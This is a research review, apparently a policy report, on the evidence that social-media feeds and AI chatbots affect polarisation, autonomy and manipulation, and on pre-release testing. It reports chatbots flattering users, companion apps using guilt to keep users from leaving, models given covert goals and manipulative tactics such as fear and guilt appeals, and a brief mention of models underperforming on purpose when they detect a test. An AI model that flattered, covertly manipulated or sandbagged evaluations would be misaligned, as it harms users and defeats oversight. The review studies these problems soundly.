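A longer experiment used Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady and his colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). The engagement-ranked feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent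 more after it.

The users with the engagement-ranked feed came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. But they didn't post, like or share significantly differently. These mistaken impressions matter for social cohesion because people who think everyone else tolerates abuse may stop objecting to it. Eight weeks was apparently too short for that to show in what users did. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to a more politically mixed platform.

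*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. Between September 2024 and February 2025, 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X saw either their normal feeds or one of five altered versions. These variously promoted constructive posts, demoted toxic ones, replaced political posts with ones likely to interest supporters of both parties, showed politicians and voters defying stereotypes, or added news from credible outlets.

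Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because participants cooled towards their own side, which is not obviously an improvement. General trust in other people, which is closer to social cohesion, rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Empathy with opponents and attitudes to political violence did not change detectably. The two most effective feeds were one that added news and one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones.

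Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with the long-term rise in American affective polarisation of about 0.6 degrees a year, which makes it equivalent to two and a half years of that rise. The comparison conveys the size of the effect but doesn't show that feeds caused that much polarisation, because adding good journalism to a feed might calm people even if the original feed had never made them angrier. The statistical evidence is also modest, since the researchers tested ten main outcomes and the effect on polarisation only just met the usual standard for significance. The result is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size.

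### Turning the algorithm on and off

Most of the Meta experiments removed something from the feeds of people who had used the algorithmic feed for years. If the algorithm had already changed whom they followed or what they believed, a few months without it might not change them back. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this by switching the algorithm on for some users and off for others.

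X let users choose between the two feeds, and about a quarter of the 4,965 participants had been using the chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events:

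| Started on the chronological feed | Stayed on it | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes. That part of the experiment had about three times as many participants, so it would almost certainly have detected an effect of the same size in the opposite direction.

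The accounts people followed help to explain the difference. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed people 20 per cent more conservative posts, 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. Some users began following conservative activists after seeing them in the algorithmic feed, and still saw their posts after going back to a chronological feed.

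But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics and got the same result, but they acknowledge that a trait they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control, might make the two groups react differently. The opinion shifts also seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

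Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation. X's algorithm therefore seems to have changed some users' opinions without making them dislike their political opponents more. An opinion shift in one direction can affect who wins an election, but it does not in itself damage social cohesion.

### Why the results differ

| | What changed | Participants and length | Effect on dislike of opponents |
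|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | About 44,000 for 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content on Facebook | 23,377 for 3 months | None detected |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | 70% less from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram | Nearly 16,000 for 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts on X | 1,256 for 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder |
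| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on or off on X | 4,965 for 7 weeks | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X | 9,386 for up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower |

The experiments that changed people's feelings about their opponents selected posts by content, while those that found no effect mostly selected them by date or source. Selecting by date or source is a much less precise way to reduce hostility, because a like-minded source may post holiday photographs and a chronological feed includes friends' recent angry posts.

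Platforms also differ in how much political content there is to remove. Political posts made up 6.9 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, but 32 per cent of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw on X. The X study excluded people who saw hardly any political posts. Removing a third of like-minded content from a feed that is mostly family news may not change much politically.

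Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but the effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was less than a quarter of that, so both results could easily be right. The Facebook experiments are strong evidence that a few months of a different feed would not transform American politics, but they could not have reliably detected effects as small as the later ones.

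Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the lack of effects on Meta's platforms may also be because users kept following accounts the algorithm had once recommended. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether are consistent with this explanation, because leaving also cut them off from those accounts. Leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In another, before the 2020 election, it seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

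Duration probably matters too, but the evidence doesn't show how. The seven-day experiment had a larger effect on warmth than the six-month one. This could mean that effects fade, or that removing nearly all the hostile posts is a stronger treatment than adding some news.

### What experiments on individuals can miss

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's alone. They can measure a feed's direct effect on its user, but not its effect on the society that the treated users and the control group share.

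Suppose that without engagement ranking, people would rate the rival party at 30 degrees. Ranking lowers each user's rating by 1 degree directly. It also rewards politicians for nastier posts, which journalists repeat on television, and this lowers everybody's rating by another 4 degrees. The average is now 25. A researcher who switches off the ranking for 1,000 people will find that they average 26 and report an effect of 1 degree, when the true effect is 5. The experiment misses the other 4 degrees because that drop affects the treated users and the control group equally.

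Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, partly because journalists and politicians would adapt to it. Milli and colleagues similarly argue that an experiment can miss some of the harm. If ranking has led people to write angrier tweets, those tweets also appear in the chronological feed, so comparing the two feeds underestimates ranking's effect. Ranking can also affect chronological feeds through sharing. In the Guess experiment, people with a chronological feed still saw what friends with algorithmic feeds had chosen to share.

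For this reason, the full effects may be larger than the small ones measured in experiments. That isn't evidence that the effects experiments miss are large, or even harmful, since angry users who lost their audience on one platform might move to another. A platform could learn more by changing the feed for everyone in some regions and not in others, although posts and television programmes would still cross between regions.

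### Evidence from other countries

The participants in all these feed experiments were American, and the United States is unusual in having two dominant parties whose supporters already dislike each other intensely. There is less evidence from other countries, and most of it comes from studies of slightly different questions.

Huszár and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared exposure to politicians in ranked and chronological feeds in seven countries, including Britain, France and Japan. In every country except Germany, the ranking amplified mainstream right-wing politicians more than mainstream left-wing ones. X's later amplification of conservative content was therefore neither entirely new nor unique to America.

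Long-term trends fit poorly with the idea that feeds are the main cause of polarisation. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, studied twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. Affective polarisation rose most in the United States and more slowly in five other countries, but it fell in six, although people in all twelve had started using the internet. Feeds could still worsen polarisation where politics is already bitter.

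Social media can also bring divided groups into contact. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Asimovic and colleagues (2021) asked some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left had a slightly lower opinion of other ethnic groups afterward than those who stayed, possibly because some of them rarely met members of those groups offline. The experiment tested Facebook as a whole rather than its ranking, but it gives reason to doubt that less social media always means more cohesion.

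### From influence to manipulation

A feed can change people's attitudes without manipulating them, as a newspaper can. To establish manipulation, an investigator would need to know how the feed produced the change and, on most definitions, also what its designers intended or whether users could see what was happening.

Feeds show some signs of bypassing people's reasoning. Twitter's users reacted to political tweets they said they did not want, which suggests that the ranking relied more on impulse than on considered choice. The users who switched to X's algorithm could hardly have known that it would more than halve the number of posts they saw from news organisations. However, Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires someone to hide the influence intentionally, and the X experiment provides no evidence about what X's engineers intended. None of these experiments tested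 whether a real feed has learned, as the simulated recommender systems did, to provoke users now so that they will click more later.

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues deliberately changed people's feelings about their political opponents. Participants did not know which feed ranking they had, but they had agreed to take part in a study. A platform that adopted one of these rankings would probably not ask its users first. The researchers themselves say that designing algorithms to shift attitudes "raises serious ethical and political questions".

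If changing people's attitudes through a ranking they cannot see is manipulation, then a feed designed to reduce hostility is also manipulative. A regulator could permit that feed and prohibit a divisive one by judging feeds only by their effect on social cohesion, but it would then have to decide how warmly citizens should feel about a political party, including the one in government.

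## Do AI systems weaken people's ability to decide for themselves?

A regulator could protect citizens' autonomy instead of deciding how warmly they should feel about a political party. Autonomy here means the ability to form beliefs and make choices by one's own reasoning and values. Nobody can measure it directly, so researchers have to ask narrower questions, each based on a different idea of what deciding for yourself involves.

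| Question | Idea of autonomy behind it | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Do people use the system more than they want to? | Following your own plans rather than your impulses | Offer people a way to limit their use and see who takes it |
| Do they notice its influence? | Deciding without hidden interference, as in Susser and colleagues' account | Slant the system, then ask users whether it was balanced |
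| Do they keep checking what it tells them? | Reasoning for yourself | Slip in bad suggestions and count how many people accept |
| Do they endorse their choices later? | Acting on your own values | Look for regret |

The answers can conflict. A woman who happily lets an assistant choose her news, clothes and holidays, and has stopped checking its choices, may still use it exactly as much as she wants and regret nothing.

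### More use than people want

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment with 1,933 American adults. The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks. These participants still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their use was habit. The researchers also gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits that they usually could not override straight away. In this group, 89 per cent chose to use the tool, and app use fell and stayed lower. Participants were also willing to pay to keep the tool, which suggests that they had been using the apps more than they wanted.

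In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott and colleagues use an economic model to estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22 per cent of participants and over an hour for 32 per cent. The paper also suggests that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, so surveys that ask people whether they overuse their phones may miss some of this use.

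This is good evidence that people spend more time on these apps than they plan to, but it is weaker evidence about recommender systems, because the experiment covered everything in the apps, including messages from friends, as well as web browsers. In the Meta experiments, a chronological feed cut daily use by about a fifth, so ranking seems to keep people on a platform. Those experiments did not establish whether users had wanted to spend that time elsewhere.

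People can also use an app exactly as much as they choose and still wish it didn't exist. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Some of the offers were real, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

| Average price set by current users | TikTok | Instagram |
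|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| To leave when the researchers were asking other students to leave too | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| For all participants at their university to leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the last case, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on the app. These shares depend on the question asked. When the researchers asked users directly whether they would prefer a world without the app, the share fell to 33 per cent for TikTok but rose to 57 per cent for Instagram. Only 5 per cent of participants said the same of a maps app. Among users who would prefer a world without the platforms, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out.

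Each of these students made a sensible decision given what everyone else was doing. They had not lost control of themselves, and nobody had deceived them, so their autonomy suffered only if deciding for yourself includes having some say over the options. A ban on manipulation would not help them, and a chronological feed probably wouldn't either, because their friends would still be on the app.

### Flattery

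A chatbot can keep people coming back by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models, since superseded, with advice from people. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels. The models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of these posts, although the forum had ruled against the writer in all of them.

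In the most realistic of the team's three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In another experiment, the effect of flattery was just as strong whether people believed an AI or a person had written the reply, so labelling chatbots as AI would probably not prevent the effect.

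One explanation is that flattery narrows people's attention. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. If so, users still reason for themselves but consider only one side of the conflict.

However, the comparison may exaggerate the effect. In the experiments with written scenarios, the non-flattering reply told people they were in the wrong. The groups could therefore differ because flattery made one surer of itself, or because criticism made the other less sure.

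Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, help to separate the two. In a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, people discussed personal problems every other day with a flattering chatbot, a challenging one or a neutral one that took no side, while a fourth group had no chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than those with the neutral one. That suggests criticism accounts for some of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found, although being certain of your views is not quite the same as feeling you were right in a quarrel.

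The flattered group was less satisfied with real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker. Both differences are small, and the flattered group did not spend less time with other people or become less willing to admit they might be wrong.

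In a separate test, 500 people tried all three chatbots without being told which was which, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice. This complicates the case for banning flattery to protect autonomy, since these people had tried the alternatives. But those who chose the flattering chatbot because they felt understood may not have realised that it agrees with everybody.

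### Dependence and companion apps

An assistant that has information about its user might be harder to resist. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 992 people, who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One chatbot had access to the earlier conversations, one had a summary of a long questionnaire the user had filled in, and one had neither.

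On the last day, participants worked on alternative uses for a household object, with an apparent bonus for plausible ideas, while an AI made suggestions, some of them impossible. People who had used the personalised chatbots accepted no more of the impossible ones than other participants did, so there was no sign that they had stopped checking. They also didn't regret their decisions more or feel less able to cope with life. After the first conversation, they were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice, perhaps because its familiarity seemed presumptuous.

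All three groups felt closer to their chatbot as the week went on and became more willing to act on its advice. Most of them also became less comfortable asking people for advice. Using a chatbot for five days may have caused these changes, regardless of what information it had about the user, but the trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison.

Longer studies have mixed results. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk every weekday for four weeks to one of five versions of a model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. *Tailored to you* reports that the warmth had some effect on attachment. A chatbot's memory of past chats had no detectable effect on users' social and emotional health, but made them more likely to see it as a friend. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than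 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who used social chatbots more later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, the researchers found evidence only that people who felt disconnected later turned to chatbots. Neither result establishes cause, because the researchers did not assign chatbot use at random.

Severe dependence seems to be rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That would be 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million people who used it each week in late 2025. Such estimates depend heavily on the measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that people's accounts of their own dependence did not match some existing measures,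 particularly those based on time spent. For example, someone who uses a chatbot all day for work may depend on it less than someone who consults it for ten minutes before every decision.

Some companies appear to exploit attachment deliberately. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined six apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. They had GPT play a user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. These included implying that leaving would hurt the companion, pressing the user with questions, and ignoring the goodbye.

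GPT played the user, so this test measured how often the AI used the tactic, not how many real people it would get to stay. Even so, this is the easiest case for a ban in this section, because the tactic is visible in the transcript and begins only after the user has said what she wants to do.

### Slanted writing assistants

Few people expect autocomplete to promote an opinion, so it is a good test of whether they notice influence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an autocomplete assistant that favoured one answer. The assistant shifted what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

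*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, including Jakesch. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some were shown suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. Their opinions were nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. Even the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions shifted towards testing. A third group, who read the same arguments as a list before writing, shifted less.

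Most users thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, with 1,097 people and four other topics, the researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the assistant's influence. By contrast, a display that Smith and colleagues tested pointed out a chatbot's tactics during the conversation and greatly reduced their effect. A warning may have to appear next to the biased text, as Williams-Ceci suggests, but the two studies differed in many other ways.

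*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with an opinionated assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ones it suggests. They are still reasoning, but someone else has chosen which ideas they start from. Nobody yet knows whether the change in opinion lasts for weeks or builds up in people who write this way every day.

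Writers may accept changes to their opinions even when they do notice them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which was which thought the writers sounded more opinionated and more competent when they had used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but still preferred the AI version after learning about them. A regulator who treats later endorsement as proof of autonomy would have to decide whether to go by the writers' objections or their preference for the AI version.

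### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments show how an AI system can affect people, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. For *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's researchers and two outside colleagues used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. By this definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS is not disempowered, as long as she still gets where she wants to go.

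The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mainly looked for conversations with the potential to disempower people. The most common severe type, in which Claude might badly distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development.

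In these conversations, Claude confirmed what users already suspected, for instance that relatives or the intelligence services were persecuting them, more often than it invented falsehoods, which it rarely did. Other users repeatedly asked it what to text a partner and sent what it wrote. In most cases, the user asked Claude to judge the situation or write the message. That looks more like people handing over decisions than having them taken away, although a chatbot that always complies makes handing them over easier.

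The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about one in 2,100) and had taken actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018 per cent (about one in 5,600). Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later wrote that "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice.

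Regret is also a poor test for false beliefs. Most users who adopted a distorted belief went on believing it, and users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They gave fewer to conversations that ended in actions they regretted. Asking people whether they endorse their choices would therefore identify a text message they regret sending, but not a conspiracy theory they still believe. Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem in their example of a man who comes to like conspiracy theories after a feed has shown him enough of them.

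The figures are rough. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and the researchers report that over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. They assessed each conversation separately and couldn't follow a person over time. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, disempowering potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest subjects. The researchers can't say whether the models or the users changed.

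### When AI helps people decide

The same technology can strengthen autonomy. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, chatbots talked people out of false conspiracy theories as well as into them, and people with fewer false beliefs can better act on their own values. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot what a clause in her lease means before deciding whether to sign.

In Cheng and colleagues' study, people who discussed a quarrel with the non-flattering chatbot were more willing to apologise than those who used the flattering one. The non-flattering chatbot also raised the other person's point of view more often. These results are encouraging, but the researchers didn't measure willingness to apologise before the conversation, so it is unclear whether the chatbot helped people to reflect or merely did no harm.

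People do not follow AI blindly either. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. The eight weeks of stealth persuasion on basic income also had very little effect. Overall, the evidence suggests that most people keep their judgement in most uses of AI, while a small share, which is still many people among a billion users, lose some of it, mainly when they ask about their own lives.

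### From individual choices to self-government

Many people can lose some autonomy without their society losing any control over its affairs. If 20,000 people a day send their partners messages they later regret, each of them suffers a private harm, but the mistakes don't push people in the same direction, so they wouldn't affect an election.

A society could also lose control without anyone feeling wronged. Suppose 1,000 residents write to a council about a plan to clear a forest, and 600 of them mildly oppose it. All 600 use the same assistant to draft their letters, and it makes every letter sound furious. They read the drafts, like them and send them. The council concludes that most of the letter writers are furious and drops a plan that residents would have accepted with a few changes. Röttger and colleagues' experiment makes the first half of this story plausible. Their writers accepted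 text that made them sound more opinionated, and another 8,798 readers found AI-assisted writing more persuasive when it distorted the writer's views more.

*Who's in Charge?* describes a larger version of this worry, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out in 2025. People now have influence because institutions need them, and they may lose it as AI takes over more of the work in the economy and culture. The Anthropic team adds that this could begin earlier, with people who work alongside AI. If people using AI outperform people working alone, but their work reflects their values less faithfully, a growing share of important work would move away from what anyone wants.

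Studies have found unwanted use of AI, unnoticed changes of opinion and some regretted decisions in individuals, but none of them measured whether a population had become less able to govern itself. The claim that AI has this effect so far rests on argument. To test it, researchers could survey residents privately and check whether councils' decisions match residents' opinions less closely where more people use AI to write to their councils.

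## How can a manipulative system be identified before release?

Comparing councils' decisions with residents' opinions would reveal damage only after it had happened, so to prevent it a regulator would have to test AI systems before the public uses them. Testers can give a system fixed prompts, have it talk to simulated users, or run an experiment with people. Prompts and simulations mainly show how often a system tries to manipulate (its propensity). Only experiments with people show how well its attempts work (its efficacy), and they do not show how the system would affect a society.

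### Prompts, simulated users and people

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with rules for scoring the replies. DarkBench, for example, checks chatbots for flattery and for tactics that keep users talking. Testers can run thousands of prompts overnight and repeat them on every new version. Before Google released its Gemini 3 Pro model in November 2025, outside testers gave an earlier version about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. Few of the replies were overtly harmful, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

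Tests of whether a model is willing to argue for harmful positions are useful for tracking changes between versions. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models were less willing to do so than earlier versions, while Gemini had become more willing.

But a benchmark can't show whether anybody would believe the replies, and it can miss manipulation that depends on who is talking. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged harmful behaviour mainly in the 2 per cent of simulated users who rewarded it. It could pass a test whose prompts did not resemble those users' messages.

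In a simulated conversation, a second language model plays the user, so testers can see how the system handles doubts and objections over many turns. They can also give the system instructions that would be unethical to test on people. The results are limited by how well the second model imitates a person, so some developers also pay for experiments with human participants.

### A test on 10,101 people

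Probably the most detailed published example is the March 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues, who tested Gemini 3 Pro in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a public policy, a pair of investments or a pair of health supplements on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups of roughly equal size:

- Some talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as winning support for high-speed rail, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
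- Some talked to a model that had a covert goal but no list of tactics, and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
- The comparison group read cards with arguments that favoured one side.

Participants gave a second rating after at least five exchanges with the model or after reading the cards. Those who crossed the midpoint towards the position the model or cards supported counted as changing sides. Those who already leaned that way counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

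The percentages below come from the study's counts, with odds ratios against the cards in brackets.

| | Read cards | AI with a covert goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
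| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |

People exposed to the model with instructions to manipulate were 2.9 times as likely as the card readers to strengthen their view of an investment (49 per cent against 17). The largest odds ratio, 4.76, is higher because it compares odds rather than probabilities.

Participants could also act on their opinions. About 40 per cent of those who had discussed a policy with either model agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34 per cent of the card readers. Those who had talked to a model were not detectably more likely to donate part of a small bonus to a campaign. In the finance experiments, about 61 per cent of those who had talked to a model staked extra money on their chosen investment, compared with 52 per cent of the card readers.

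The model did worst on health, where the version with only a covert goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's views. This may be due as much to the cards as to the model. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, while participants found the model repetitive on this subject. A company that tested its system only on health advice could easily conclude that the system was harmless.

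Results also varied by country, especially between India and the other two. The researchers pooled the groups for that comparison, so it shows how readily people in each country changed their minds or took action, not the effect of the AI alone. The variation is still a good reason not to assume that a test in the UK applies in India.

The experiment did not include people who talked to an AI that openly argued for one side, so a regulator cannot tell how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from ordinary persuasion in a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge the problem by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy".

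### Counting manipulative cues

To measure propensity, the researchers consulted outside experts and chose eight manipulative cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' taxonomy:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear that exaggerate or invent a danger
- othering and maligning, such as unfairly blaming a group of outsiders
- making people doubt their own memory or judgement
- making people doubt those around them, or institutions such as the news media
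- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity.

A language model then checked every reply in the public policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the model given only a covert goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt.

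The AI judge was reliable only in clear cases. It was right on 94.8 per cent of examples that outside experts had labelled as clearly containing a cue or clearly free of one. On a harder set, mostly replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched people's labels only 57.3 per cent of the time. Human labels weren't a firm standard either. In a small sample of hard cases, agreement between the experts and ordinary people was slightly below 0, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' agreement with the AI judge was 0.15.

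False alarms probably don't explain most of the 8.8 per cent, because the judge flagged only 1.9 per cent of replies in simulated conversations where the model's sole task was to help the user decide. But a company facing a fine could dispute many of the individual findings, and might find an expert to support it.

The extra manipulation seemed to achieve surprisingly little. On public policy, the model told to manipulate used manipulative cues in more than three times as many replies as the other model, yet it got 49 per cent of opponents to change sides, compared with 46 per cent for the other. By a rough calculation, the true rate for the model told to manipulate could be anywhere from 3 points lower to 9 points higher than the other model's, so the tactics may have helped somewhat.

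Across the three topics, the instruction to manipulate made a significant difference on 3 of 12 measures, two of them in health. The judge counted cues only in the policy conversations, so the study can't show whether more frequent cues caused those differences.

Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since people were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations that contained them. People were more likely to do so in conversations where the model maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

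### Testing for a technique or an effect

Counting cues suits a ban on techniques because an inspector can do it before anyone is harmed and repeat it for each new version. But a limit on these eight cues would have missed the more effective part of the problem, the covert goal. A company could drop the scaremongering, keep that goal and still change nearly as many minds about public policy. The list also omits misleading selections of true facts and the volume of facts that seems to make chatbots persuasive.

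A rule against hidden goals would cover both models. But the researchers wrote those goals into the models' instructions, and any company that builds a service on someone else's model can do the same after release. Testing the original model shows how well it would follow such an instruction, but not whether a particular service contains one.

A ban based on effect would cover the quieter model too, but it would also cover a chatbot that changed minds through open and accurate argument. Regulators would need experiments with people on each important subject in each country, and would have to decide which updates were big enough to require new experiments. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act excludes honest persuasion by requiring both a manipulative or deceptive technique and significant harm, so investigators there need evidence of both.

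### Why simulated users mislead

Tests on simulated users produce much more alarming figures. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory had ten models try to change another language model's opinion. They succeeded in 82.2 to 98.8 per cent of conversations. In a second test, they manipulated another model's vote in 65.3 to 94.4 per cent of attempts.

In these tests, Gemini 3 Pro shifted the simulated voter's opinion in 98.8 per cent of conversations. In Google DeepMind's tests, it got only about half of the people who disagreed with it on policy to change sides, even when it was instructed to manipulate them. The Shanghai researchers used a different measure, counting any movement in the intended direction as a success. That very low bar helps to explain why nearly every model cleared it.

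The Shanghai researchers also see a problem with using language models as listeners. Developers train these models to be helpful and agreeable, which makes them poor stand-ins for a stubborn voter. When the researchers retrained one small model to hold its ground, persuaders shifted its opinion 62 per cent less on average. The persuaders had not changed, so the original scores must have measured the listener's compliance as well as the persuaders' skill. The ranking of persuaders also changed between tests. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate in the opinion test and the highest in the voting test.

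Simulated users can also change how the tested system behaves. In Google DeepMind's simulations, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5 per cent of replies when the model had instructions to use them and 22.3 per cent when it had only a covert goal. Both rates were more than twice those with people. In both settings, though, the model used more cues when instructed to, so simulation may be useful for comparing two versions of a system even if the percentages are a poor guide to how often either would use cues with people.

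A model might be able to read a conversation and predict how much the person's opinion changed. Shen and colleagues tested four models on their 1,035 conversations, giving each model the person's starting opinion. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, far better than the near-zero results for most detectors of manipulative tactics. But the predictions were typically off by 20 to 22 points on a 100-point scale. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the average change every time would have been almost as accurate.

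A capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. A model that concealed its ability to manipulate would make the results of all three kinds of test unreliable.

### The harm that researchers can't cause

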